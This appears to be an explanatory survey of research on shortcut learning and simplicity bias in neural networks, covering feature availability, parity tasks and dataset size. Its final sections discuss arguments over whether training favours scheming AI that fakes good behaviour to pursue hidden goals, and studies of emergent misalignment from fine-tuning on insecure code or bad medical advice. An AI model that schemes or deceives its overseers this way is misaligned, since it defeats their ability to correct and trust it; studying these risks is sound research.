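When both features were right 90% of the time, Hermann and colleagues' networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive than the other.

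Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data, in which the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64-fold. When the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut was amplified 32-fold, ReLU and tanh networks were more biased than a network with no activation function, and a single hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to produce a bias. A linear network can cancel the amplification by shrinking the shortcut's weights by the same factor, so the best linear fit is the same at every scale, although training may reach it at a different speed.

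A shape's size has the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on a blank image and used the colour of each to encode a feature. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on these images. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew with its size. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even if the square was the better predictor.

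They found the same pattern in Waterbirds. When the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, a ResNet-18 was far more sensitive to the background's predictivity than an optimal classifier would be. It recognized birds on the "wrong" background more often when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour. None of these changes affects how often the background matches the bird, so predictivity can't explain the improvement.

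### The kernel proof

Hermann and colleagues also prove a result about very wide two-layer networks, using the neural tangent kernel. They stretch one feature slightly and calculate how much this changes the function the network learns. A network is biased if it is more sensitive to one feature only because that feature is more available.

For linear networks, the sensitivity to both features is always equal, whatever their availability. For ReLU networks, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

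a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is the availability of each feature and μ is its class separation, as before. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a · μ. If the two are equally predictive, it always favours the more available one.

This gives a rough exchange rate between the two properties. Against a core feature that is right 90% of the time, a shortcut needs at least this much extra availability to win:

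| Shortcut is right | μ | Availability needed, relative to the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of the time | 1.04 | 1.24 times |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.9 times |
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.1 times |

These figures are only a guide because the proof assumes that examples within a class differ very little and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference in sensitivity also does not appear until the ninth derivative. The theorem therefore shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

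### Cue order in networks and in take-the-best

Take-the-best ranks cues by validity, which depends only on how often a cue is right and wrong. Recording the football-team cue as 64 instead of 1 would not change its validity or the rule's decisions, but it could change the answers of a ReLU network trained on the same table. Both methods may rely on a single feature, but take-the-best chooses the most valid one it can find in the sample, while a network can end up using a less valid one because its values are larger.

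According to the kernel result, the two orders coincide when the more predictive feature is at least as available as the other, or when its lead in class separation outweighs its lower availability. An analyst working with a spreadsheet can make the orders coincide, at least roughly, by rescaling every column to the same spread. Rescaling "bird" and "background" in a photograph is harder, because the network first has to learn to extract them from the pixels.

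The comparison is a little unfair to networks for the same reason. Take-the-best starts from a table in which someone has already described each city with a list of yes-or-no facts. If a table listed "has webbed feet" and "stands in front of water", take-the-best would easily rank the feet first. It is protected against availability partly because someone prepared the table.

### Shortcuts that come from crowded data

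A feature can also be available because most training examples contain it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study linear networks on clustered data, where the examples that fit the shortcut form large clusters and the exceptions form small ones. They define features as the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which are patterns that the network learns at different speeds.

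In the simplest case, the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other. If cluster k contains a share π_k of the data, its centre has length m_k and all clusters have variance σ², then its direction has the eigenvalue

λ_k = σ² + π_k m_k²

and, after training on squared error, a weight of size

w_k = π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²)

With centres of equal length, larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training, but only if the examples within each cluster vary. Suppose m = 1, two clusters each hold 45% of the data, and two each hold 5%. With σ² = 0.5, a large cluster's direction gets a weight of 0.47 and a small one's gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98.

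Lim and colleagues' result is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two papers measure different things. Lim and colleagues' weights are the best linear fit to the skewed training data, so ordinary regression would find the same ones. The shortcut dominates because the data contain few exceptions to it, and a preference in gradient descent isn't needed to explain this. Hermann and colleagues subtract this effect of the data by comparing each network with an optimal classifier.

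Lim and colleagues also test whether networks learn shortcuts because training pushes towards ever larger margins. They prove that a linear network trained with a very strong version of Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on outputs learns the same boundary as one trained with squared error. That boundary still relies on the shortcut, so the push towards larger margins can't be the only cause.

For a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and celebrity photographs, researchers measured how well different sets of labels align with the top eigenfunctions. "Shortcut labels" aligned better than the true labels. The researchers had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so the alignment is more informative than the unsurprising match between those labels and the predictions.

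The paper lists several limits. The theory covers linear networks on idealized clusters, and the part about learning speed assumes infinite width. A longer cluster-centre vector raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so the eigenvalues may not show how much a shortcut influences the trained network. The alignment measure can also miss one shortcut when a stronger one is present.

### Features that networks learn but don't use

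A network that relies on the background may still have learned what birds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

Retraining only the last layer therefore works here too. Doing so on a small set with equal numbers from each group raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity photographs, where blond men are the rare group.

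Average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by the training mix, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Giving the background less weight makes predictions worse when the background still correlates with the type of bird, but better for the groups where that correlation fails. This is a less-is-more effect under distribution shift, but getting it required knowing which feature was unreliable.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned some of the bird features they use before training on Waterbirds, although the networks trained on stacked images had no such pretraining. Retraining the last layer only partly corrected the preference for texture. Doing so on repainted images raised a ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

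Other researchers had reported that last-layer retraining helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement over ordinary training when the balance between groups really was the same. The gains come mainly from better-balanced data, which some methods supply indirectly by giving more weight to images the first network got wrong. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data the method can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

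This makes networks look somewhat more like take-the-best, which also learns about every cue in training but uses only a few to decide. In both cases, new data in which the shortcut fails can correct the choice of cues without retraining from scratch.

### Unequal accuracy with balanced data

Waterbirds has an obvious flaw that more balanced data would fix. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) shows that networks can still perform better on some groups than others when every group has the same number of examples and group membership doesn't help predict the label.

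They first train a separate network on each group and take the difference in accuracy, d̃. This is the gap to expect if one group is simply harder. Then they train one network on both groups and measure the gap again, d. The amplification factor is

k = d / d̃

If k is above 1, training the groups together has widened the gap.

Their controlled test combined pairs of classes from CIFAR-100. In one example, the easy group was flowers against aquatic mammals and the hard group was medium-sized mammals against carnivores. The network had to put flowers and one of the hard classes in the first category and everything else in the second. It learned the easy group much faster. It eventually fitted both groups' training images perfectly, but the performance gap between the groups on new images stayed larger than expected from training on each group separately.

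Over 30 such tasks, ResNet-18 had k = 1.19 ± 0.12. LeNet, an older and much smaller network, had k = 0.84 ± 0.04. But LeNet was less accurate overall, and a network that does badly on everything has less room for a gap between groups. Amplification in ResNet-18 peaked early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so early stopping again hurts the harder group. Wider networks showed less amplification.

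Simplicity bias is a plausible explanation, though the evidence for it is mixed. Bell and Sagun added a penalty that controls how sharply the output can change with the input. Low settings push the network towards simpler functions and high settings towards more complex ones. If a preference for simplicity causes the amplification, the low settings should have made it worse, but every setting they tried brought k below 1.

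They found similar gaps in two more realistic tasks. In the first, a ResNet-18 estimated age from photographs of faces, with equal numbers of images and the same spread of ages for each race label. It was least accurate for faces labelled black, and in all but one comparison with another group, the gap was larger than predicted from separate training. For faces labelled white, the gaps were smaller than predicted. In the second task, a model recognized household objects from homes around the world. It was less accurate for the poorest quarter of households than for the other three quarters, again by more than predicted, but the researchers couldn't match the types of object across income groups.

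For the faces, Bell and Sagun reduced the gap by unbalancing the data. Adding about 60% more images labelled black narrowed the gap with every other group. Showing the network the existing ones twice as often also helped, but less.

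## Coloured digits and noisy parity: how the amount of data changes what is learned

Adding data can change which features a network uses. Marty and colleagues' theory of when this happens treats learning as a way of compressing the training labels.

### Labels as a message

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender could transmit every yes-or-no label at one bit each, or first describe a model that predicts the labels and then transmit only the information missing from its predictions. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a label to which the model gave probability p. That is 0.07 bits for p = 0.95 and 4.3 bits for p = 0.05, so with a cue that is right 95% of the time, each label takes about 0.29 bits on average.

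The whole message for N labels has the length

total = L + N · c

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and c is the average cost per label. Some of that cost may come from noise that no model can predict. It is the same for every model, so only the excess matters when comparing them.

Now take a simple model with costs L₁ and c₁, and a more complex one that predicts better, so L₂ is larger than L₁ but c₂ is smaller than c₁. Setting the two totals equal gives the crossover point:

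N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (c₁ − c₂)

The simple model gives the shorter message with fewer than N* examples, and the complex model does with more, because its savings on each label then add up to more than the extra length of its description.

This example uses three models and invented numbers. The shortcut model might use the background behind a bird, the robust model might use the bird itself, and the third model might also use faint traces of where each picture came from.

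| Model | Model cost (bits) | Excess cost per label | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Every cue | 5,000 | 0.02 | 5,020 | 5,200 | 7,000 |

The robust model overtakes the shortcut at 900 / 0.20 = 4,500 examples, and the model that uses every cue overtakes the robust one at 4,000 / 0.08 = 50,000. Between those sizes, the robust model gives the shortest message.

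Such a window does not always exist. If the robust model took more than 3,600 bits to describe, the shortest message would switch directly from the shortcut to the model with every cue, at 17,500 examples. If the shortcut were always right, it would need no extra bits to encode the labels, so no amount of data would displace it. This agrees with the results on stacked images, where networks ignored the photographs when the digit always matched the class.

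The theory may even cover Shah and colleagues' slab networks, which kept using a linear feature that was right only 95% of the time. That feature carried no information about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, so a compressor using it would need one extra bit to encode each of those labels. It would switch to the slabs only if learning them took less than about 4,000 extra bits. Shah and colleagues didn't measure how many bits that would take.

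### Digits with colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether the digit was 5 or higher. Each image came from one of two environments. In one, green went with low digits and red with high ones, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn.

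The second experiment made shape the simpler choice. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a network using only shape to 85% accuracy. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. But each image also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at its right edge, which was one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify an image's environment, and therefore what its colour meant. Since the colours followed the flipped labels, colour and watermark together predicted every label.

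To predict the crossovers, Marty and colleagues needed to measure how hard each feature is to learn. They trained networks on increasing numbers of examples, with all the other features shuffled, and recorded how well each network predicted the labels that came next. A feature's model cost is the total number of bits the network needs to encode the labels beyond what it would need at its final accuracy. If a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 for the next 900 and 0.1 from then on, the model cost is 100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.4 = 450 bits. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples.

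They then trained networks on the full images and shuffled one feature at a time to see which ones the networks used. In the first experiment, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In the second, networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data they switched to the watermarks.

The crossovers also moved as predicted. When the colours were less reliable, the networks switched to shape with less data. Similarly, raising the shortcut's cost per label from 0.30 to 0.50 in the invented example would move its crossover from 4,500 to 2,250. When there were more watermark patterns, the networks needed more data to switch to watermarks. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed crossover sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, because they used both features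 near a crossover and the theory considers only models that use one or the other.

This is a close match, but it depends heavily on the measure of complexity, which Marty and colleagues calculated from how quickly the same kind of network learned each feature. So the theory predicts which feature a network will use when several are present, given how fast it learns each one alone, but it can't predict which features will be slow to learn. The test also used only small networks with two hidden layers, because each complexity estimate requires training many networks from scratch.

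The order in which networks learn features during training can resemble the order in which they learn them as the dataset grows. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on coloured digits learn the colour quickly and rely mainly on the digit only later.

### When fewer examples protect a network

More data eliminated the colour shortcut in the first experiment because colour was less predictive than shape. This is the usual argument for collecting more data. The house-price results are consistent with it, since take-the-best lost its lead over regression as the sample grew.

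The second experiment supports using less data when the watermarks might change. They help only as long as new images carry the same patterns. If someone replaced the watermarks, a network trained on a large data set would lose the information it relies on, while one trained on a medium-sized set would still recognize digits. More data would then have made predictions worse, even if collecting it and training on it took no effort. Of the network results so far, this is the closest match to a less-is-more effect under distribution shift. It also resembles Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument that ignoring information helps when the future may differ from the past.

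The effect is hard to use on purpose, though. In the invented example, someone with 100,000 examples who expects conditions to change would do well to keep only 10,000 of them, but with 3,000 the model would learn the shortcut. Held-out data from the same source can't show how many to keep, because accuracy on that source rises at both crossovers. Held-out data from the new conditions could, but it may be better to use such data to retrain the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, than to throw examples away.

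The full sequence of shortcut, robust feature and unreliable detail also combines results from the two experiments. The second had no useful colour shortcut, so its networks mostly memorized examples when the training set was small.

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining moves the crossovers, because a network that already recognizes shapes needs fewer bits to learn a new one. If pretraining reduced the bits needed for the robust model from 1,000 to 300, that model would overtake the shortcut at 1,000 examples instead of 4,500. Pretraining could also reduce the bits needed for unreliable details, and the window would then close earlier.

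### Parity on a hidden subset of bits

Marty and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving. Paren instead limited the number of training steps and found that more data could then reduce accuracy on new examples from the same source.

Paren's task was parity on a hidden subset of bits. Suppose the strings have six bits and the hidden subset is positions 1, 3 and 4. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. In 101100, all three are ones, so the answer is 1. Flipping bit 3 would change the answer to 0, but flipping bit 2 would not affect it. As with full parity, a learner that misses even one relevant bit can only guess, so it gains almost nothing from finding part of the subset.

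In Paren's data, half of the bits are relevant, so a 16-bit string has 12,870 possible sets of relevant bits. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 20 examples are nearly always enough in principle to identify the right one, but networks trained by gradient descent need far more.

With parity, an experimenter can vary predictivity and availability separately. Longer strings make the feature less available, and noise makes it less predictive, for example when the rule gives the right label only 80% of the time.

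Paren compared a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which each layer feeds the next. Each training run lasted up to 10,000 steps of 256 examples. With 8,000 different training strings, the MLP reliably learned parity on strings of up to 16 bits, and with 80,000 it managed 22. The transformer also learned 16-bit parity from 8,000 strings, but it did worse with more:

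| Different training strings | Passes through the data in 10,000 steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99.7% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 97.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 68.4% | 73.6% | 100.0% |
| New strings at every step | none repeated | 50.0% | 50.1% | not tested |

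With 2,400 strings, the transformer fitted its training data but got a tenth of new strings wrong, which is ordinary overfitting. With 80,000 strings, it failed even on the training data after 10,000 steps because it had not finished learning. After 100,000 steps, it had learned the rule perfectly.

The drop in accuracy is therefore an effect of optimization speed, not a less-is-more effect in Gigerenzer and Brighton's sense, because it disappears with more training. A small data set is still the better choice when training is limited to 10,000 steps. In one comparison, Paren used 30 times as much data, a network twice as wide and twice as many steps, and got worse results.

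A schedule can combine the advantages of small and large training sets. Paren trained on a tenth of the 80,000 strings for the first part of the run and on all of them for the rest. Of the three schedules tried, the best used the small set for 90% of the steps.

Paren also argues that diverse data slow the transformer even when the number of steps grows with the data. On 22-bit strings, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but 77.1% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. But a network can raise its training accuracy by memorizing, which is easier with fewer strings. Test accuracy was 59.7% with the smaller set and 70.2% with the larger, so the network with more data had learned more of the rule.

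Parity is much more complex for a network than its short formula suggests. Specifying the relevant subset of an 18-bit string takes only 16 bits, but after training on 2,400 examples, the transformer was still close to guessing on new strings. By Marty and colleagues' measure, encoding each of those training labels would have taken about one bit, so the rule takes the transformer more than 2,000 bits.

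### Why repetition can speed up learning

An earlier paper by other researchers, *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), reports that, on three tasks with a fixed training budget, transformers did much better with fewer examples repeated several times than with examples used only once. One task was to predict the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices, which normally takes a transformer with 8 or 12 layers. Of 30 four-layer transformers trained on smaller data sets, four reached 99% accuracy.

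*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the speed-up to the way layers depend on each other. In the two-weight network, each weight changed at a speed proportional to the other weight. Likewise, the first layer of an MLP, which has to find the relevant bits, learns slowly while the output weights are small. A small data set makes the output weights grow faster because its chance correlations are larger. Their typical size in N random examples is about 1/√N, or 1/128 for 16,384 examples. When the network reuses the same examples, these correlations keep pushing its weights in the same direction, whereas with new examples at every step they average out.

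If this is right, the correlations don't need to be informative about the task. Liu and colleagues tested this by training MLPs on a small set with random labels, then on a large set with the true ones. The random labels sped up later learning about as much as real labels did. When they instead adjusted each layer's starting weights or learning rate, the advantage of small data sets shrank greatly and sometimes vanished.

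Their experiments also rule out an explanation based only on the number of repetitions. They trained MLPs on strings of 20 bits, six of them relevant, and used every training example once per step, so the number of repetitions per step didn't depend on the size of the data set. Learning took 1,500 steps with 16,384 strings and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible strings. Each step also required far less computation with the smaller set, so learning from it took about a hundred times less computation in total.

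Liu and colleagues found the slowdown in both transformers and MLPs, which qualifies Paren's contrast between them. One possible reason for the different results is that Paren trained the MLPs with Adam, while Liu and colleagues used plain gradient descent, where small gradients mean small steps.

They don't expect the effect everywhere. It doesn't occur in linear regression, and they doubt it would be visible in most ordinary text, which lacks a clear structure and already contains many near-duplicates. They think it is more likely to appear in formal reasoning.

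### Noisy features and complex features

When Paren made the parity rule less reliable, the MLP often memorized its noisy training examples and did badly on clean test strings, while the transformer more often learned the underlying rule. But on long strings with little noise, the MLP did better, and more data increased its lead.

In a harder test, each example contained six parity features. Five were short but weak, each right 60% of the time. The sixth was always right but used up to 14 bits. A majority vote of the five weak features, as in tallying, is right 68% of the time, so a network could raise its accuracy from 68% to 100% by learning the sixth.

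With 8,000 examples, both networks usually failed to use the strong feature when it had 10 or more bits. With new examples at every step, the MLP improved in every setting, while the transformer often got worse. Memorizing was no longer possible, and the transformer sometimes learned nothing within 100,000 steps.

Another data set had five features that increased in both size and accuracy, from a 4-bit feature that was right 60% of the time to a 12-bit feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached nearly 78% accuracy, far higher than any MLP. On larger data sets, the MLPs were clearly better than the transformer.

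Paren attributes both the strength and the weakness of transformers to a stronger simplicity bias. The comparison can't establish that, because the networks also differed in size and training. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights as an MLP of the same width setting, and a lower learning rate. Unlike the MLP, it was also trained with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Both are standard ways of preventing overfitting and may account for some of the transformer's resistance to noise.

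### Earlier work on transformers and sensitivity

The idea that transformers have an especially strong simplicity bias comes from comparisons with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* measured sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes to an input that flip the answer. Transformers with random weights mostly computed simple functions, as did the plain networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied. The transformers' functions were also less sensitive than those of LSTMs.

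The paper then reports results for transformers and LSTMs trained on the parity of 4 out of 40 bits, with 5% to 20% of the training labels wrong. Transformers got every new string right, while their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, so they had not fitted the wrong ones. LSTMs fitted every training label but did no better than chance on new strings. When the parity depended on all 40 bits, LSTMs learned the rule easily while transformers struggled.

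The paper explicitly says that its results don't directly explain the transformers' resistance to noise, so they don't show that low sensitivity caused it. Transformers overfitted when they had only 1,000 training strings. On two collections of film reviews, they did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs.

Later theory helps explain why transformers struggle with sensitive functions. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that transformers can compute highly sensitive functions such as full parity, but only with precisely set weights. For long inputs, tiny changes to those weights tend to make the function much less sensitive. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights has some strings for which no single-bit change affects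 the answer. The result is too strong for inputs of practical length, since it implies that transformers shouldn't be able to learn to copy the first bit of a string, which they learn easily.

### Training on corrupted inputs

Noise can also affect the inputs instead of the labels. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped input bits at random during training and tested the networks on clean inputs. Transformers did well on parity and on majority votes over an odd number of bits, much better than LSTMs did, but they usually failed on random functions.

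The main reason is that corrupting the inputs can change which rule predicts best. Suppose the answer is 1 only if three bits are all ones, and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped. If the network receives 111, the probability that the original was 111 is 0.7³ = 0.34, so 0 is the better answer. The best rule for the corrupted data is therefore to answer 0 every time. It is wrong for 12.5% of the corrupted strings, compared with 16.4% for the true rule. Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the true rule remains the best one when their inputs are corrupted.

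For random functions, the best rule for corrupted inputs is on average less sensitive than the true one. Across 3,200 such functions, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted data, which is why they got clean data wrong. A learner with no simplicity bias would make the same mistake if it minimized errors on the corrupted data. When fewer than about 10% of the bits were flipped, however, the true rule was usually still the best one for corrupted inputs.

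To isolate the effect of simplicity bias, Peters and colleagues looked for a function whose true rule predicts corrupted data almost as well as the best rule. Their function gives 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones, and they flipped a fifth of the bits. The best rule for the corrupted data also gives 1 when two bits are ones. Its error rate is only 0.4 percentage points lower than the true rule's, but it is simpler, with a sensitivity of 2.6 instead of 3.5. Transformers moved towards this rule, which is wrong for 11% of clean strings, while LSTMs memorized their training data.

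The simpler rule is still slightly more accurate on the corrupted data, so its success alone doesn't prove a simplicity bias. Better evidence is that transformers could learn the true rule when Peters and colleagues changed the bias by adding a loss term that penalizes low sensitivity. (The paper's abstract says that the term penalizes high sensitivity, but its method section shows the opposite.) This worked only for a narrow range of penalty strengths, and it failed on a majority vote over four bits, where the simpler rule had a much larger advantage on the corrupted data.

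## The dispute over whether simplicity favours scheming AI

Experimenters could shuffle one feature at a time in the slab data or the coloured digits to find out which features a network ignored. Some AI safety researchers apply simplicity bias to a model's goals, which are much harder to test. A scheming AI, or schemer, behaves well during training so that it can pursue hidden goals later. If it gives exactly the answers that training rewards, its loss is the same as an honest model's, so which of the two training produces depends on inductive bias. Similarly, the digit and the photograph in the stacked images both fitted every label, and the networks used the digit.

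### The argument from simple goals

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a preference for simplicity favours schemers. Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Hubinger adds up three parts of a model:

complexity = world model + optimization procedure + goal

Hubinger assumes that every candidate has the same world model, which represents the world, and the same optimization procedure, which finds actions that serve the candidate's goal. An honest model needs the goal its developers intended, which may be as complicated as acting in accordance with human values. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it pursue that goal later. Training can therefore produce a schemer with a very simple goal.

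Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of a program, in a language such as Python, that does what the network does. That length depends on the language, so Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters (weights) the network uses for the task. Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable to begin with, because that would make "training prefers simple models" true by definition.

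Training may favour simplicity in a more substantial sense for two reasons. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters frees the rest for other work that earns reward. The network may also favour simple functions before training starts, as in the experiments with random weights.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, a millionth of the total. But a schemer has to understand honesty and reward too, or it couldn't fake good behaviour. It can therefore save only on the parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit address can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a typical honest goal needs at most 50 more parameters (one twenty-billionth of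 the model) than the simplest goal a schemer could have.

Saving fifty parameters is a small advantage compared with the extra reasoning a schemer needs to do, such as working out when to defect. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning might itself require parameters, which Hubinger's calculation doesn't include.

The estimate is less reassuring if simplicity works through the prior. Under a prior that halves a function's probability for every extra bit of complexity, as in the Boolean experiments, 50 extra bits make a goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely. So whether 50 bits is negligible depends on why training favours simplicity. But the Boolean experiments measured the complexity of lists of answers, and nobody in this dispute has measured a prior over goals.

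Carlsmith notes that if training strongly favoured simple goals and nothing else mattered, a model trained to collect gold coins might instead learn to maximize hydrogen, should that be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. Goals connected with the training task may be easier to adopt because the model already uses those concepts, but this would also make the intended goal easier to adopt.

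### The overfitting parody

Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument is that many goals could motivate scheming and few make a model honest, so schemers outnumber honest models among the possible models that earn high reward. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer. This argument does not depend on a preference for simplicity.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope responded in February 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on the AI Optimists blog. They apply the same reasoning to overfitting. A network that generalizes must give particular answers on new inputs, while one that overfits can give any answer. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so by this reasoning training should produce a network that overfits.

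Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the training problems would get about one in 20,000 new problems right. But the networks in the experiment they cite did generalize to new problems.

SGD can reach solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a second set of data. The networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing scores 50%. Their weights were often close to those of the network that ordinary SGD found, which scored 98.5%.

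Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives all outcomes equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting provides no evidence about what training finds, and put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

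The Boolean experiments included a learner much like the one in this parody. It picked uniformly among all the functions that fit its examples and did no better than chance, so counting functions is a bad guide to whether networks will generalize. But Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check networks, whose results reflect a count of weight settings, did far better than chance. Many more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so this count predicts that networks will generalize. The parody therefore refutes arguments that count functions, but not all counting arguments.

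### What to count instead

Hubinger made much the same reply in the discussion under the essay, agreeing that counting functions is unsound but arguing that one has to count algorithms instead. One of the essay's authors answered that it is unclear what a network's algorithm is supposed to be, apart from the network itself and the function it computes. The author also asked for a count based on Gaussian processes, which describe very wide random networks. Hubinger liked the idea but said it is hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception, and neither side produced the count.

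A later comment under the essay calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". For example, a program might end with "the goal is", followed by ten bits that select one of 1,024 goals, one of which is helpfulness. The counting argument is that all 1,024 programs have the same length, so a prior based on length gives helpfulness a probability of 1/1,024 and the other goals combined 99.9%. The simplicity argument is that a program that leaves the last ten bits to chance needs ten fewer bits of specification than one that specifies helpfulness, which gives the same factor of 1,024.

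This defends the logic of the counting argument but doesn't establish its conclusion, because the probabilities depend on the code. If training made helpfulness so central that two bits were enough to select it, its probability would be 1/4. The example also assumes that every goal leads to equally good behaviour in training, which is true only of models already capable of scheming. The comment accepts that counting is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think such scheming isn't a realistic possibility. It also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against schemers if training favours fast algorithms, though perhaps only very slightly.

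Carlsmith finds a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument more compelling. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so without a reason why training would avoid schemers, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would apply to overfitting, since there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit.

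The reply shows that hazy arguments can mislead. Researchers tested large networks on new data and found that they generalize, but such tests wouldn't settle whether a model is scheming, because a capable schemer would do well on them too. Refuting an argument for scheming also doesn't make scheming improbable, so a figure of 0.1% needs separate evidence.

Whether an agent learns a simple mistaken goal can depend on whether its training data contain counterexamples. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run right instead. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. Similarly, networks trained on the stacked images learned the photographs when the digit was wrong 1% of the time. Counterexamples can therefore correct simple mistaken goals, but they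 help less with a schemer, which would collect the coin in every training episode wherever it was.

### Bad medical advice

Language models offer a related test of what training does when a narrow rule and a broad rule both fit the data. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The narrow rule "write insecure code" also fitted the data, so fit alone doesn't explain why the model learned something broader.

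Anna Soligo and Ed Turner investigated this in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* by trying to make a model learn to give bad advice only about medicine, using 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work well. The model was still broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad, and when the share was much smaller, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice either. They succeeded by adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside medicine.

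| Training data and method | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice elsewhere | under 5% | 0% |
| Penalty on changes outside medicine | up to 65% | 0% |

They then compared the narrow and the general solutions, using three ways of fine-tuning a single layer. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations (the outputs of its units). In all three, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data with smaller weight changes. It also tolerated noise better. They mixed the learned weights x with a random direction y at right angles to them,

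x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

and the narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level ε. When they removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

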